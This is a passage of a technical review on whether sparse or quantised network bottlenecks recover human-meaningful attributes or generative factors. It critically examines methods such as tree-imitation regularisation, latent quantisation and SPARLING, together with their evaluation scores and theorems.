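Zoologists identify birds by traits such as crown colour and beak shape, but most bird datasets used to train classifiers label only the species. If the species depends on the traits, a network trained on species labels might also learn the traits. Ali and colleagues combined a quantised layer, an L1 penalty and a decision tree to encourage this. They scored the network's features against lists of human attributes not used in training. A later version appeared as *Weakly Supervised Discovery of Semantic Attributes* (2022).

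### The problem and its ambiguity

Suppose each image $x$ has hidden yes-or-no attributes $f_1(x),\dots,f_n(x)$, only a few of which are present in any one image. Its class is $y(x)=t(f(x))$, where $t$ is a shallow decision tree, so a short series of tests on the attributes determines the class. The training data include each image's class but not its attributes. The aim is to learn an encoder $F$ whose rounded and binarised features, $b(q(F(x)))$, match $f(x)$.

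Ali and colleagues acknowledge that recovering unlabelled attributes is an ill-posed problem, because different sets of attributes can produce the same classes. For example, suppose that red crowns and hooked beaks each occur in 10% of birds, independently, and that each of the four combinations is a species. One feature for the crown and one for the beak identify the species. One feature for the crown and one for "exactly one of the two traits" also identify it, and a decision tree with two tests can use either pair.

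Sparsity helps here. With on-or-off features, the first pair averages 0.2 active features per bird and the second averages 0.28, so an L1 penalty favours the first. But if the layer has room for a third feature, the penalty again slightly favours a separate feature for each combination. Here those features are class detectors, one for each species except the most common, and they average 0.19 active features per bird.

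The best argument for adding a tree to a sparse bottleneck seems to be that limiting the tree's depth discourages class detectors. Each detector test separates only one species from the rest, so the three detectors need three tests in a row, while the two traits need only two. A tree of depth 8 has enough leaves for all 200 species, but it could single out only eight of them if every feature were an on-or-off class detector.

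Some ambiguity remains even with both constraints. The network could keep the crown feature and split the beak feature in two, one for hooked beaks on red-crowned birds and one for hooked beaks on other birds. That code also averages 0.2 active features, and a tree can decode it in two tests.

### The network and its training

The encoder is a ResNet-50, a standard image network. With $r$ bits, a step of $s$ and a smallest feature of $x_{\min}$, the quantiser computes

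$$z=\mathrm{round}\big(\mathrm{clip}(-x_{\min}/s,\,0,\,2^r-1)\big),$$

$$q_i=\mathrm{round}\big(\mathrm{clip}(z+x_i/s,\,0,\,2^r-1)\big).$$

Here $z$ is the level that represents zero. The backward pass uses the clipped straight-through estimator. The smallest and largest features set the range, so they also receive a gradient through $s$ and $z$.

Two classifiers read the rounded features $v=q(F(x))$. One is $G$, a neural network with two fully connected layers. The other is a decision tree $T$ of limited depth, in which each test compares a single feature with a threshold and each leaf holds a list of class probabilities. (Ali and colleagues call the tree "multivariate" because it outputs a whole list of numbers.)

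The loss for one image is

$$2\,\ell(G(v),y)+\ell(G(v),T(v))+0.001\,\lVert v\rVert_1,\qquad \ell(u,t)=-\sum_{i=1}^{k} t_i\log u_i ,$$

where $k$ is the number of classes. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy with the correct class. The second is a soft cross-entropy, which is lowest when $G$ gives the same probabilities as the tree. If an image reaches a leaf with probabilities of 0.7 for one species and 0.3 for another, this term pulls $G$ towards 0.7 and 0.3, even if the correct answer is the first species. The third is the L1 penalty. An early draft applied it to a randomly masked set of features, but the version with the results below applies it to all of them.

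Training alternates between the network and the tree. During an epoch, gradient descent updates $F$ and $G$, and the program stores each image's rounded features and the probabilities $G$ assigned. At the end of the epoch, the CART algorithm, which picks one test at a time, builds a new tree from scratch to predict those probabilities rather than the labels. The second loss term trains $G$ to match the tree from the previous epoch, so it is absent from the first epoch, when no tree exists yet. Training stops once accuracy on a validation set has dropped for the second time.

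No gradient passes through the tree, because its output is constant within each leaf. The tree can influence the encoder only through $G$, by setting targets that are easier to reach when a few thresholds on the features separate the classes.

### The convergence results

Ali and colleagues call this mutual imitation "intersection regularization", because it looks for a network close to something a tree can compute. If $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\omega$ for the tree's, the objective without the L1 penalty is

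$$Q(\theta,\omega)=\mathcal L[G_\theta,y]+\mathcal L[G_\theta,T_\omega],$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the average loss over the training set. They prove two results about an equilibrium, a pair $(\theta,\omega)$ at which changing either part alone cannot lower $Q$.

The first assumes that $Q$ is convex in $\theta$ for every tree, that its gradient in $\theta$ changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, and that each tree is the best possible one for the current network. It also assumes that the best $\theta$ for each tree exists and stays within a bounded region, and that the classification loss grows without limit as $\theta$ does. With a learning rate $\mu<1/\beta$, the value of $Q$ then converges to that of an equilibrium. The proof rests on the fact that neither step can raise $Q$:

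$$Q(\theta_t,\omega_t)\le Q(\theta_t,\omega_{t-1})\le Q(\theta_{t-1},\omega_{t-1})-\eta\,\lVert\nabla_\theta Q\rVert^2,\qquad \eta=\mu\big(1-\tfrac12\beta\mu\big).$$

Since $Q$ cannot fall below zero, the gradient must shrink to zero, and convexity then implies that $\theta$ is nearly the best response to the tree.

The second result replaces the perfect tree with a gradient step on $\omega$. It requires $Q$ to be twice differentiable and convex in each set of parameters separately, with bounded slopes and a downhill direction at every saddle point. The parameters then converge to a local minimum that is also an equilibrium.

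An equilibrium can still be a poor solution. Suppose the network outputs a single number $\theta$, the correct answer is 0, and there are only two trees, which output 2 and −1. With squared errors, $Q=\theta^2+(\theta-T)^2$, where $T$ is the output of the chosen tree. If training starts with the first tree, the network settles at $\theta=1$, where $Q=2$, and it stays there because the first tree is still the closer of the two. With the second tree, $Q$ could have fallen to 0.5.

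The actual method also breaks the assumptions, because the loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, CART doesn't find the best tree, and a tree's structure has no gradient. More importantly, the two results show that a network and a tree can come to agree under idealised conditions, but they don't show that the features they agree on are the hidden attributes a zoologist uses.

### Scoring the match

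Binarising $n'$ features of $r$ bits gives $2^{r+1}n'$ entries $g_1,g_2,\dots$, including complements. For 1-bit features, half of these entries are duplicates, because "not at 0" means the same as "at 1".

The score first finds the best entry for each attribute and averages the results:

$$d(f\Vert g)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j F_1(f_i,g_j).$$

It then does the reverse, finding the best attribute for each entry, and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages:

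$$d(f;g)=\frac{2\,d(f\Vert g)\,d(g\Vert f)}{d(f\Vert g)+d(g\Vert f)} .$$

Ali and colleagues call this feature fidelity and report it out of 100. The first average is low if some attributes have no matching entry, and the second is low if many entries match no attribute on the list. The early draft used only the first average, which a large enough collection of arbitrary features could raise.

The tree and the score agree fully only for 1-bit features, because a tree tests whether a feature is above a threshold, and a single entry can't always express that test.

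### Results on four datasets

The experiments used four sets of photographs: CUB-200-2011 (200 bird species, 312 attributes), AwA2 (50 kinds of animal, 85 attributes), and aYahoo and aPascal (12 and 20 classes of everyday objects and animals, both with 64 attributes). Training sets ranged from 1,850 images for aYahoo to 26,125 for AwA2.

Ali and colleagues compared their method with nine others, most of them designed to find the distinctive parts of an image. They quantised the second-to-last layer of each network and chose its width (128, 256 or 512) and number of bits (1 to 4) by validation accuracy. They also trained simpler versions of their own network. The table gives fidelity, with classification accuracy in brackets.

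| Model | CUB | aYahoo | AwA2 | aPascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with the highest fidelity | 40.7 (85.4%) | 58.9 (97.7%) | 80.3 (96.1%) | 57.6 (79.2%) |
| Quantised network | 40.2 (80.1%) | 55.8 (98.1%) | 80.3 (95.3%) | 56.3 (74.8%) |
| Quantised network with a soft tree as classifier | 32.1 (39.0%) | 35.8 (58.2%) | 68.8 (52.1%) | 33.8 (47.7%) |
| Quantised network with L1 | 41.8 (80.6%) | 59.2 (97.6%) | 83.3 (94.8%) | 59.8 (75.1%) |
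| Full method (L1 and imitation of a tree) | 42.6 (79.8%) | 61.5 (96.9%) | 84.7 (94.5%) | 61.7 (75.1%) |

The full method has the highest fidelity on every dataset, beating the best earlier method by 1.9 points on birds and by 2.6 to 4.4 points elsewhere. It loses at most 1.2 points of accuracy compared with the plain quantised network, and gains slightly on aPascal. The most accurate earlier method classified 88.2% of the birds correctly, compared with 79.8% for the full method. But the earlier method's fidelity was only 36.8, so a better bird classifier doesn't necessarily have features closer to the human list.

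About two thirds of the improvement over the plain quantised network comes from the L1 penalty. Imitating a tree adds another 0.8 points on birds and 1.4 to 2.3 points on the other datasets. There are no error bars, so the gain on birds in particular could be noise. It is also unclear whether imitating a tree would help without the penalty, because the remaining variant instead replaces $G$ with a soft decision tree, which gradient descent can train. Both accuracy and fidelity collapse in that variant, so a tree seems to work much better as something for the classifier to imitate than as the classifier.

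The experiments give the least evidence about quantisation itself, because every network went through the quantiser before scoring and no variant trained the same network with continuous features. The plain quantised network beats the best earlier method only on AwA2, by 0.05 points. These results therefore give no sign that quantisation alone brings features closer to human attributes.

The gains are spread across many attributes. The full method matched 48 of the 85 AwA2 attributes better than the plain quantised network did, by at least 0.05, and matched three worse. On aPascal it did better on 38 of 64 attributes and worse on three, and on aYahoo it did better on 23 and worse on four.

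### What a match with an attribute shows

A feature with a high F1 score for an attribute may still respond to something else in the same images, such as another trait the animals share.

AwA2 has clear cases of this. It assigns attributes to whole classes rather than individual photographs, and these include "smelly", "timid", "nocturnal" and "hibernate". No photograph shows that an animal hibernates, so a feature that matches this attribute must respond to visual cues that identify the species that do. Ali and colleagues want to include attributes of this kind, and give carnivore and omnivore as examples. But such a feature might amount to a memorised list of species. Testing it on species absent from training would show whether it does, but here the test images came from the same classes as the training images.

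A feature that detects only one class can also score fairly well on an attribute. If $k$ equally common classes share the attribute, a feature that detects one of them perfectly has a precision of 1 and a recall of $1/k$, so its F1 score is $2/(k+1)$. That is 0.67 for two classes and 0.5 for three, even though the feature represents only a class the network was trained to recognise.

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the difference with two features of an SAE trained on the bird photographs. One is active mainly on gull-like species, and the other on various kinds of birds with a white throat and black eyes. The second is much closer to what a zoologist would call an attribute, but the first would also score well on any trait that most gulls share.

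### How much of the score comes from the search

Taking the best match out of thousands inflates the score, because some features will fit an attribute by luck. The effect is largest when there are few classes. Suppose an attribute holds for four of 12 classes, and each of 512 features is active on four classes chosen at random. There are 495 ways to choose four classes out of 12, so the chance that at least one feature fits the attribute perfectly is

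$$1-\left(\tfrac{494}{495}\right)^{512}\approx 64\% .$$

The best aYahoo network had 512 on-or-off features and 12 classes, so a feature can easily match an attribute well in such a small dataset. Perfect matches are harder because real attributes vary between images of the same class.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) measures the effect with untrained SAEs. Their best-match F1 scores rose steadily on datasets of both birds and everyday scenes as the number of features grew from 128 to 4,096. The paper therefore subtracts an untrained SAE's score from the trained SAE's score. Ali and colleagues made no such correction, and their second average only partly makes up for its absence.

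However, the number of candidates probably doesn't explain their lead over earlier methods. The closest competitor had twice as many binary entries as the full method on aYahoo, AwA2 and aPascal. The full method had more only on birds (16,384 against 1,024). The comparisons between versions of their own network are even less open to this objection, because all four versions had the same number of features and bits.

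Common attributes also inflate the score. An entry that is always 1 has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share $p$ of images with the attribute, so its F1 score is $2p/(1+p)$. That is 0.18 for an attribute in 10% of images but 0.67 for one in half of them. Because of the complements, even a feature stuck at one level on every image has half of its entries always at 1 and the other half always at 0. If the most common attribute occurs in 60% of images, this useless feature adds an average of 0.375 to the second half of the score.

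This may be why AwA2 scores are so high, since its list includes traits that many animals share, such as having a tail. One of the nine earlier methods classified only 7.2% of the AwA2 images correctly but had a fidelity of 66.2. On CUB, the bird dataset, the same method had an accuracy of 9.8% and a fidelity of 33.0. A network can classify badly and still have informative features, so these fidelity scores are not a true chance level. But they suggest that much of an AwA2 score of 84.7 or a CUB score of 42.6 is not due to the method being tested.

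A good baseline needs to keep the attributes' frequencies. *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) shows this by predicting properties of concepts from the internal vectors of the language model BERT. When the researchers replaced each concept's properties with the same number of randomly chosen ones, the predictions were still clearly better than for a table of random numbers. A comparison with random numbers alone would have suggested that BERT represented these meaningless properties.

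The search can also underrate a layer. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, groups of features consistently matched bird attributes better than the single best feature did. A layer that splits "hooked beak" between two features, as in the earlier example, would score lower even though a person could easily combine them.

### Attributes that the labels don't depend on

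The method assumes that the class is a function of the attributes, but many attributes do not affect the class. One of the 64 attributes for aYahoo and aPascal is "occluded", meaning that something hides part of the object. A tree in front of a car does not change the car's class, so the classification loss does not reward a feature for occlusion, and the L1 penalty discourages keeping one.

In the extreme case, the network gives every image of a class the same code, so its features can record only which classes an image might belong to. If 10% of the images in every class are occluded, the best such feature for detecting occlusion is always active and has an F1 score of 0.18. The score is higher for an attribute that depends partly on the class. If a red crown appears only on the males of certain species, and half the photographs of those species show males, a feature that detects those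 species has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for red crowns. This gives an F1 score of 0.67, which could easily be mistaken for partial success at detecting the crowns themselves.

In practice, networks rarely discard everything that varies within a class. This encoder also started from weights trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and stopped training early, so some of its features may come more from those labels than from the bottleneck. *Contrastive Learning and the Emergence of Attributes Associations* (2023) nevertheless claims that networks trained on class labels carry "merely class information". It favours contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar codes to altered copies of the same image.

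Its evidence comes from grouping classes into larger sets and asking a classifier to tell the sets apart. In one test, 98% of the groupings were easier to tell apart than the original classes when the features came from contrastive learning, but 68% were harder when the features came from training on labels. This suggests that training on labels does little to organise features around properties that several classes share. The result doesn't justify the word "merely", because the features can contain a grouping that is hard to read out with a simple classifier.

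A network trained on class labels may also learn shared attributes more weakly than distinguishing ones. *CHiQPM* (2025) includes a toy example with three classes and seven features, some exclusive to the correct class and some shared with a similar class. At the average activation in the bird dataset, the gradient on an exclusive feature is about 4,000 times as large as on a shared one. Cross-entropy training depends on what separates a class from its closest rivals, so a trait that all the likely classes share receives only a small gradient.

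### Later methods with the same aim

No later work seems to have used or tested this method directly, but several methods pursue the same goal differently. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, make the connections between features and classes discrete instead of the features. They start with an ordinary trained network, choose 50 of its 2,048 features and assign exactly five to each class. The score for class $c$ is the plain sum of its five features,

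$$y_c=\sum_{j\in S_c} f_j ,$$

where $S_c$ is the set assigned to it. An optimisation program picks the features and sets together, so that each feature correlates with its classes and duplicates other features as little as possible. The rest of the network then trains further with the assignment fixed.

This rules out the simplest class detectors by design. With 200 bird species and 50 features, each feature serves 20 species on average. Norrenbrock and colleagues contrast this with an earlier sparse method that used 731 features for the same birds, where some features had 99% of their activation on a single class. Their own model classified 85.1% of the birds correctly, against 86.6% for the ordinary network. (Both used photographs cropped to the bird, so the accuracy isn't comparable with the figures in the table.)

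The features also became nearly two-valued without any rounding. A measure of how cleanly a feature's values split into two groups rose from 74.4 to 96.0 out of 100. Discrete connections may therefore have some of the same effect as a quantiser.

Norrenbrock and colleagues compared species rather than scoring individual features against attributes, because they thought polysemantic features were still likely and hard to measure. For the 25 pairs of species that human annotators had described most similarly, they divided the similarity of the model's feature sets by the similarity of the human descriptions. The ratio was 47.9% for their model and 34.0% for the ordinary network. The 47.9% figure implies that such pairs share at most 2.4 of their five features on average, compared with 0.5 if features were assigned at random. In one pair, the model used the red eye to distinguish shiny cowbirds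 from bronzed cowbirds, as the human annotations do. However, the measure covers only pairs that should be similar, so a model that made all species look alike would also score well.

Other researchers form the features without class labels. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains SAEs on the activations of DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, for 24,800 photographs of *Heliconius* butterflies. Some of these species have evolved to look almost identical. For three such pairs, the researchers used species labels only afterwards, to rank the features by how well they separated the two species. In every pair, the top feature corresponded to a trait that experts already use, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch on the forewing. Three to five of the top five features did, depending on the pair. These features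 are sparse but continuous, so recovering unlabelled attributes doesn't require a discrete layer.

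## When does a bottleneck find the factors that generated the data?

Nobody has a complete list of the traits behind a photograph of a bird, so a feature that matches no listed attribute might still be a real trait. Synthetic images avoid this problem. A researcher picks a few factors, such as an object's colour and size, and a program draws an image for each combination of their values. The researcher can then check whether a network that was never given the factors has found them.

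### Why good reconstruction isn't enough

Suppose the factors $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are independent and an unknown invertible function turns them into an image. They are identifiable if every model that fits the images and meets the stated assumptions recovers them, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the features or rescaling each one.

Independence alone doesn't make them identifiable. Let hue $s_1$ and size $s_2$ be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative Gaussian distribution. Then $u_i=\Phi^{-1}(s_i)$ are independent Gaussians, and rotating them by 45° gives two more independent Gaussians. Converting these back gives

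$$s_1'=\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad s_2'=\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_1-u_2}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

The new features $s_1'$ and $s_2'$ are also independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A hue of 0.5 and a size of 0.9 become 0.82 and 0.18, and both new numbers mix hue with size. An autoencoder with features $s_1'$ and $s_2'$ can reconstruct every image perfectly, so the images alone can't distinguish the intended pair from this one. Recovering hue and size requires a further constraint, and the question is whether a discrete or sparse bottleneck can provide it.

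*On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) proves a theorem for one kind of discreteness, in which the probability density of the factors jumps at certain thresholds. For example, objects might suddenly become much more common above a certain size, whatever their colour. Any smooth invertible mixing of the factors bends these jumps but doesn't remove them, so a network that straightens them into a grid recovers which cell each input belongs to, up to the order and direction of the axes. The theorem holds even if the factors are correlated.

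The thresholds here are in the data, whereas the designer or training sets those of an ordinary quantiser. In *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) turn the theorem into a training penalty. They estimate a smoothed density for the features and reward steep "cliffs" in it whose positions don't depend on the other features. They report better results than their baselines on every benchmark, but call the step from theorem to practical criterion far from straightforward.

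### Latent quantisation

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, use a simpler constraint with no such guarantee. They train an autoencoder in which each feature has its own codebook of ten learned numbers, and the quantiser replaces the feature with the nearest of them. With encoder $F$ and quantised features $z$, the quantise loss

$$\mathcal L_{\text{quantise}}=\lVert \mathrm{sg}(F(x))-z\rVert^2$$

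moves the codebook values towards the encoder's outputs, and a commitment loss does the reverse. Both have a weight of only 0.01, which leaves the network free to rearrange its levels. The reconstruction loss reaches the encoder through the straight-through estimator. The last ingredient is unusually strong weight decay, which shrinks all the network's weights a little at every step.

The argument for this design is that reusing a small set of values in many combinations encourages the decoder to give each value a consistent meaning. With two features of ten levels each, every level appears in ten codes, so moving one level changes all ten, whereas an entry in a codebook of 100 whole vectors can move without changing the others.

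Quantising alone does not make the features match the factors. With ten hues and ten sizes, there are 100 kinds of image. Two ten-level features can't reproduce the rotated features from the earlier example, which would need more than ten levels each. But the autoencoder could still assign the 100 kinds of image to the 100 codes in any of $100!\approx10^{158}$ ways and reconstruct them all. Only about $3\times10^{13}$ of those assignments give hue one feature and size the other. These assignments allow a simpler decoder, because it needs to learn ten hues and ten sizes instead of 100 unrelated images. Weight decay is meant to favour simple decoders. Hsu and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture and admit that they don't know why the method works as well as it does.

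### Measuring whether features match factors

They also introduce three scores, together called InfoMEC. The scores start from the share of the uncertainty about factor $s_i$ that knowing feature $z_j$ removes,

$$N_{ij}=\frac{I(s_i;z_j)}{H(s_i)},$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. Modularity (InfoM) asks whether each feature is about only one factor. For each of the $n_z$ active features, it divides the largest $N_{ij}$ by the sum over all $n_s$ factors. It then averages and rescales so that the worst possible score is 0 and the best is 1:

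$$\text{InfoM}=\frac{\dfrac1{n_z}\displaystyle\sum_j\dfrac{\max_i N_{ij}}{\sum_i N_{ij}}-\dfrac1{n_s}}{1-\dfrac1{n_s}} .$$

For example, suppose there are six factors, and a feature removes 60% of the uncertainty about colour, 20% about size and 20% about shape. Its ratio is 0.6 and its rescaled score is 0.52.

Compactness (InfoC) does the same with the roles exchanged, so it is high when only one feature carries information about each factor. Explicitness (InfoE) measures how well a linear model can predict the factors from all the features together. Hsu and colleagues treat modularity as the most important, which makes sense for a reader who wants to name one feature at a time. But modularity ignores how much information a feature carries, so a feature that removes 1% of the uncertainty about colour and none about the other factors gets the maximum score of 1.

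### Results and ablations

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets. Shapes3D shows simple objects in a room, Falcor3D shows one scene under varying lights and cameras, and Isaac3D shows a simulated robot arm. MPI3D has camera images of a real robot arm. The table gives averages over the four.

| Autoencoder | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
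| β-VAE (continuous, with noise and a penalty on information) | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Vector codebook | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Vector codebook, strong weight decay | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Latent quantisation, no weight decay | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Latent quantisation, one codebook for all features | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Latent quantisation, full method | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Quantisation without weight decay raises modularity from 0.40 to 0.63, and weight decay adds another 0.13. Weight decay can't explain the whole gain, because the continuous autoencoder's weight decay was also tuned. The gain is large compared with the 95% confidence intervals, which mostly extend 0.02 to 0.04 on each side. On Shapes3D, the full method reaches a modularity of 0.95. When Hsu and colleagues changed one feature at a time and decoded the result, one factor usually changed, and sometimes two did.

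Explicitness hardly improves, and on MPI3D it falls from 0.72 to 0.63. Mutual information does not depend on the order of the levels, so a feature can be perfectly modular even if its levels correspond to the sizes in a scrambled order. A person would then have to learn what each level means separately. Reconstruction is about as good as the continuous autoencoder's on three datasets, but on Shapes3D the squared error is nearly three times as large.

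In *Tripod*, Hsu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) later called quantisation alone unsatisfactory. They replaced the learned codebooks with a fixed tanh grid and added two penalties, one on statistical dependence between features and one on any feature changing how another affects the image. On the same benchmarks, modularity averaged 0.78, only slightly above the original 0.76, and explicitness averaged 0.90.

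### Scalar or vector codes, shared or separate codebooks

*Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (Baykal, Kandemir and Unal, 2024) tested the choice of codebook more directly. During training, its model uses Gumbel-softmax to sample levels from one codebook of 64 numbers shared by all the features. A penalty on total correlation, which measures how far the features are from being independent, makes the model a "factor-quantised" autoencoder.

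On Shapes3D, replacing the 64 numbers with 64 vectors of length 16 halved the reconstruction error but cut modularity from 0.69 to 0.47. With the independence penalty, modularity fell from 0.84 to 0.51. This is probably because longer vectors can carry more information, so the model can reconstruct the data with less organised codes. Without the penalty, Baykal and colleagues' modularity scores also fell from 0.75 with 32 codebook values to 0.51 with 128, a drop as large as the one from numbers to vectors. These scores don't support their conclusion that the number of codebook values matters little.

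The argument for a shared codebook is that factors differ in how many values they have, so a fixed number of levels per feature is too few for some and too many for others. On Isaac3D, the features for lighting direction (six values) used more codebook entries than the feature for wall colour (four values). But without the penalty, modularity was about the same with shared and separate codebooks, whereas Hsu and colleagues found separate codebooks better on three of four datasets. The newer comparison also changed the number of levels and how the network selects them, so it can't show which kind of codebook is better.

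More worryingly, Baykal and colleagues measured lower modularity for latent quantisation itself than the original paper did, with 0.71 rather than 0.95 on Shapes3D, 0.52 rather than 0.78 on Isaac3D and 0.31 rather than 0.61 on MPI3D. They used a different network, and their listed settings for the method include no weight decay. The lack of weight decay may well explain the gap on Shapes3D, where the original version scored 0.69 without it, but the other two gaps are too large for it to be the only cause. On MPI3D, two continuous models had a modularity of about 0.4, better than any of the scalar-quantised ones. The factor-quantised model was best on a different measure of modularity, based on which features a trained predictor relies on, but Baykal and colleagues say that no method reached an acceptable level on this dataset, the only one with real camera images.

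### Extreme sparsity

*SPARLING* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2026) uses labels and sparsity instead of reconstruction and rounding. Its main example, DigitCircle, is a noisy 100 × 100 image with three to six different digits arranged in a circle. The label lists the digits counterclockwise, starting from the smallest. An encoder $g$ processes a 17 × 17 window around each pixel and outputs a ten-channel layer, from which a second network $h$ computes the list. The labels don't specify the digits' shapes or positions. The hope is that each channel learns to detect one digit.

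The layer has 100,000 entries, and an average image has 4.5 digits, so a perfect detector would have a density (the share of non-zero entries) of 0.0045%. To get close to this, the layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z-t)$ with a separate threshold $t$ for each channel. After each batch of values $z_n$, the threshold moves to

$$t_n=0.9\,t_{n-1}+0.1\,Q_{1-\delta}(z_n),$$

where $Q_{1-\delta}(z_n)$ is the number that a share $\delta$ of the channel's values exceed. Gradient descent doesn't change $t$, so the network can't trade density for accuracy.

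Training fails if it starts at the final density, because the network receives almost no learning signal. It therefore starts with a dense layer, and validation accuracy is measured every 200,000 examples. If accuracy is above a target, the density $\delta$ falls by a quarter and that accuracy becomes the new target. Otherwise the density stays the same, and the target drops by two percentage points before the next check. Going from a fully dense layer to 0.005% density takes about 35 reductions.

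The nonzero activations are still continuous. Gupta and colleagues found that rounding them to 16 levels had almost no effect on accuracy, and that their exact size mattered less as the layer became sparser.

### The identifiability theorem

Gupta and colleagues call the true intermediate events, such as a particular digit at a particular place, motifs. Their theorem concerns an encoder with on-or-off outputs that sees only a local window and has exactly the true density. If the whole network's error rate is below $\epsilon$, the error in locating and naming the motifs is below $k\epsilon$ for some constant $k$. It makes three assumptions about the data:

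- Motifs never come close enough for the areas around them to overlap.
- The motifs contain everything the label depends on, each one's appearance is independent of the rest of the image, and the background has the same statistics everywhere.
- Deleting a motif, or changing its kind, produces another plausible image with a different label in at least a share $\alpha$ of cases.

The proof starts by assuming that the encoder gets motifs wrong. Because its density is correct, the encoder can't activate everywhere, so it must either miss some motifs or use one channel for two kinds. Each output depends only on a small window of the image, so the encoder makes the same mistake at the same rate wherever that motif occurs. Some pairs of images with different labels then give $h$ the same input, so $h$ must mislabel at least one image in each pair.

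The constant $k$ is very large. In the proof it is

$$k=\frac{16\,m^2\,A\,n(n-1)}{N\alpha^2},$$

where $N$ is the average number of motifs per image, $m$ is the average number of the commonest kind, $n$ is the number of kinds, and $A$ is the number of positions in the area around a motif. For DigitCircle, $N=4.5$, $m=0.45$, $n=10$ and $A=33^2$. With $\alpha=0.25$, $k$ is about 1.1 million, so the theorem guarantees nothing until the error rate is below one in a million. The trained networks got about 2.6% of lists wrong. The theorem therefore shows that the labels contain enough information to determine the motifs, but it doesn't explain why training found them at such an error rate.

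### Finding digits from labels alone

In an early draft from 2023, Gupta and colleagues report that the encoder identified the correct digit 98.84% of the time when each channel was matched to the digit it fit best. The table compares the later results with those from an L1 penalty. Both kinds of layer compute a shifted ReLU, so they can represent the same networks and differ only in training. The list error is the share of the output that needs editing, false positives are activations away from any digit, and confused digits are those detected by the wrong channel.

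| Training | Active entries per image | List error | False positives | Missed digits | Confused digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARLING | 5 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 37,000 | 0.7% | 99.99% | 0% | 50% |
| L1, λ = 1 | 4,600 | 2.9% | 99.9% | 0% | 48% |
| L1, λ = 2 | 21 | 70% | 91% | 58% | 46% |
| L1, λ = 10 | 28 | 73% | 98% | 85% | 34% |

With a weak L1 penalty, the network solves the task but spreads the information over thousands of activations, and with a strong one it fails. The comparison with SPARLING isn't quite fair to L1, though, because SPARLING also fails without its gradual schedule, with list errors around 70%, and Gupta and colleagues describe no such schedule for the L1 penalty.

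Small differences in density matter a lot. At 1.1 times the minimum density, confusion and false positives were below 1% in eight of nine runs in the early draft. At 1.5 times the minimum, both were substantially higher, although the lists were still more than 95% correct in every run. So a network can be accurate and sparser than almost any SAE while its features still mix up digits.

Tightening the density within a run makes the digits less confused but slightly increases list error, so accuracy alone doesn't show when to stop tightening. Across runs, though, lower list error goes with less confusion, so a user without the true motifs can train several networks and keep the most accurate.

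The method also worked on images of mathematical formulas, where the label is the LaTeX code, and on recordings of spoken digits, including new speakers. Most motif errors averaged below 10%, except for missed symbols in formulas. The encoder ignored fraction bars and often parentheses or plus signs. The second network could infer these from the layout, so it could predict the labels without the encoder detecting them. This failure is expected when the assumption about deleting motifs doesn't hold.

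Gupta and colleagues then edited the layer, changing every motif of one kind in an example to another kind. The output changed as predicted in 99.3% of cases for DigitCircle, 86.1% for formulas and 93.4% for speech, so $h$ mostly uses the channels as a reader would expect.

### What the two constraints assume

Latent quantisation has no sparsity penalty and SPARLING doesn't round during training, so neither tests the full sparse discrete bottleneck. Latent quantisation needs no labels and suits properties that every image has, such as the colour of the floor, while SPARLING suits small objects that are usually absent and finds only those that affect the label.

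The benchmarks fit latent quantisation unusually well. Shapes3D has factors with 10, 10, 10, 8, 4 and 15 values, which multiply to 480,000, exactly the number of images. The other three datasets also contain every combination once, so the factors in all four are independent. They are also discrete and nearly free of noise. In natural photographs of birds, beak shape correlates with diet and habitat, many combinations never occur, and size varies continuously. A single feature that combined two correlated traits could then incur a smaller L1 penalty than two separate features, and a continuous factor has no natural places for the quantiser's thresholds. Hsu and colleagues are concerned that they may have overfitted their method to such benchmarks.

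DigitCircle is equally convenient for SPARLING. The ten channels match the ten digits, training images are unlimited, and every channel has the same density because the digits are about equally common. When Gupta and colleagues let the density vary between channels by using one threshold for the whole layer, some channels came to represent several digits. Natural concepts differ greatly in frequency, and nobody knows in advance how many there are or how often each occurs.

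Their test on real data uses RNA splicing, where a cell cuts sections out of an RNA molecule. The motifs are sites where proteins bind, and the labels are the places where the cell cuts. Binding sites can overlap, and their surroundings aren't independent of them, so the theorem doesn't apply. The network predicted the cuts reasonably well. It also identified the binding proteins better than a random baseline, but it missed more sites than the baseline. Earlier work by the same group had recovered better motifs from this kind of data, but it started from approximate models of where each protein binds.

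## Can a discretised network be rewritten as a state machine or a set of rules?

A discrete layer can pass on only a finite number of different vectors. If it produces few enough of them in practice, one could make a table that lists each vector and what the network does with it. The table would replace part of the network, and a person could check it line by line. This idea suits recurrent networks especially well because they apply the same layers at every step, so one table could describe their behaviour on sequences of any length.

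### Inserting a bottleneck into a recurrent policy

A recurrent policy chooses actions from a stream of observations, such as the frames of a video game, and keeps a memory vector between steps. If $f_t$ holds the features of the current observation, the new memory and the action are

$$h_t=\delta(f_t,h_{t-1}),\qquad a_t=\pi(h_t).$$

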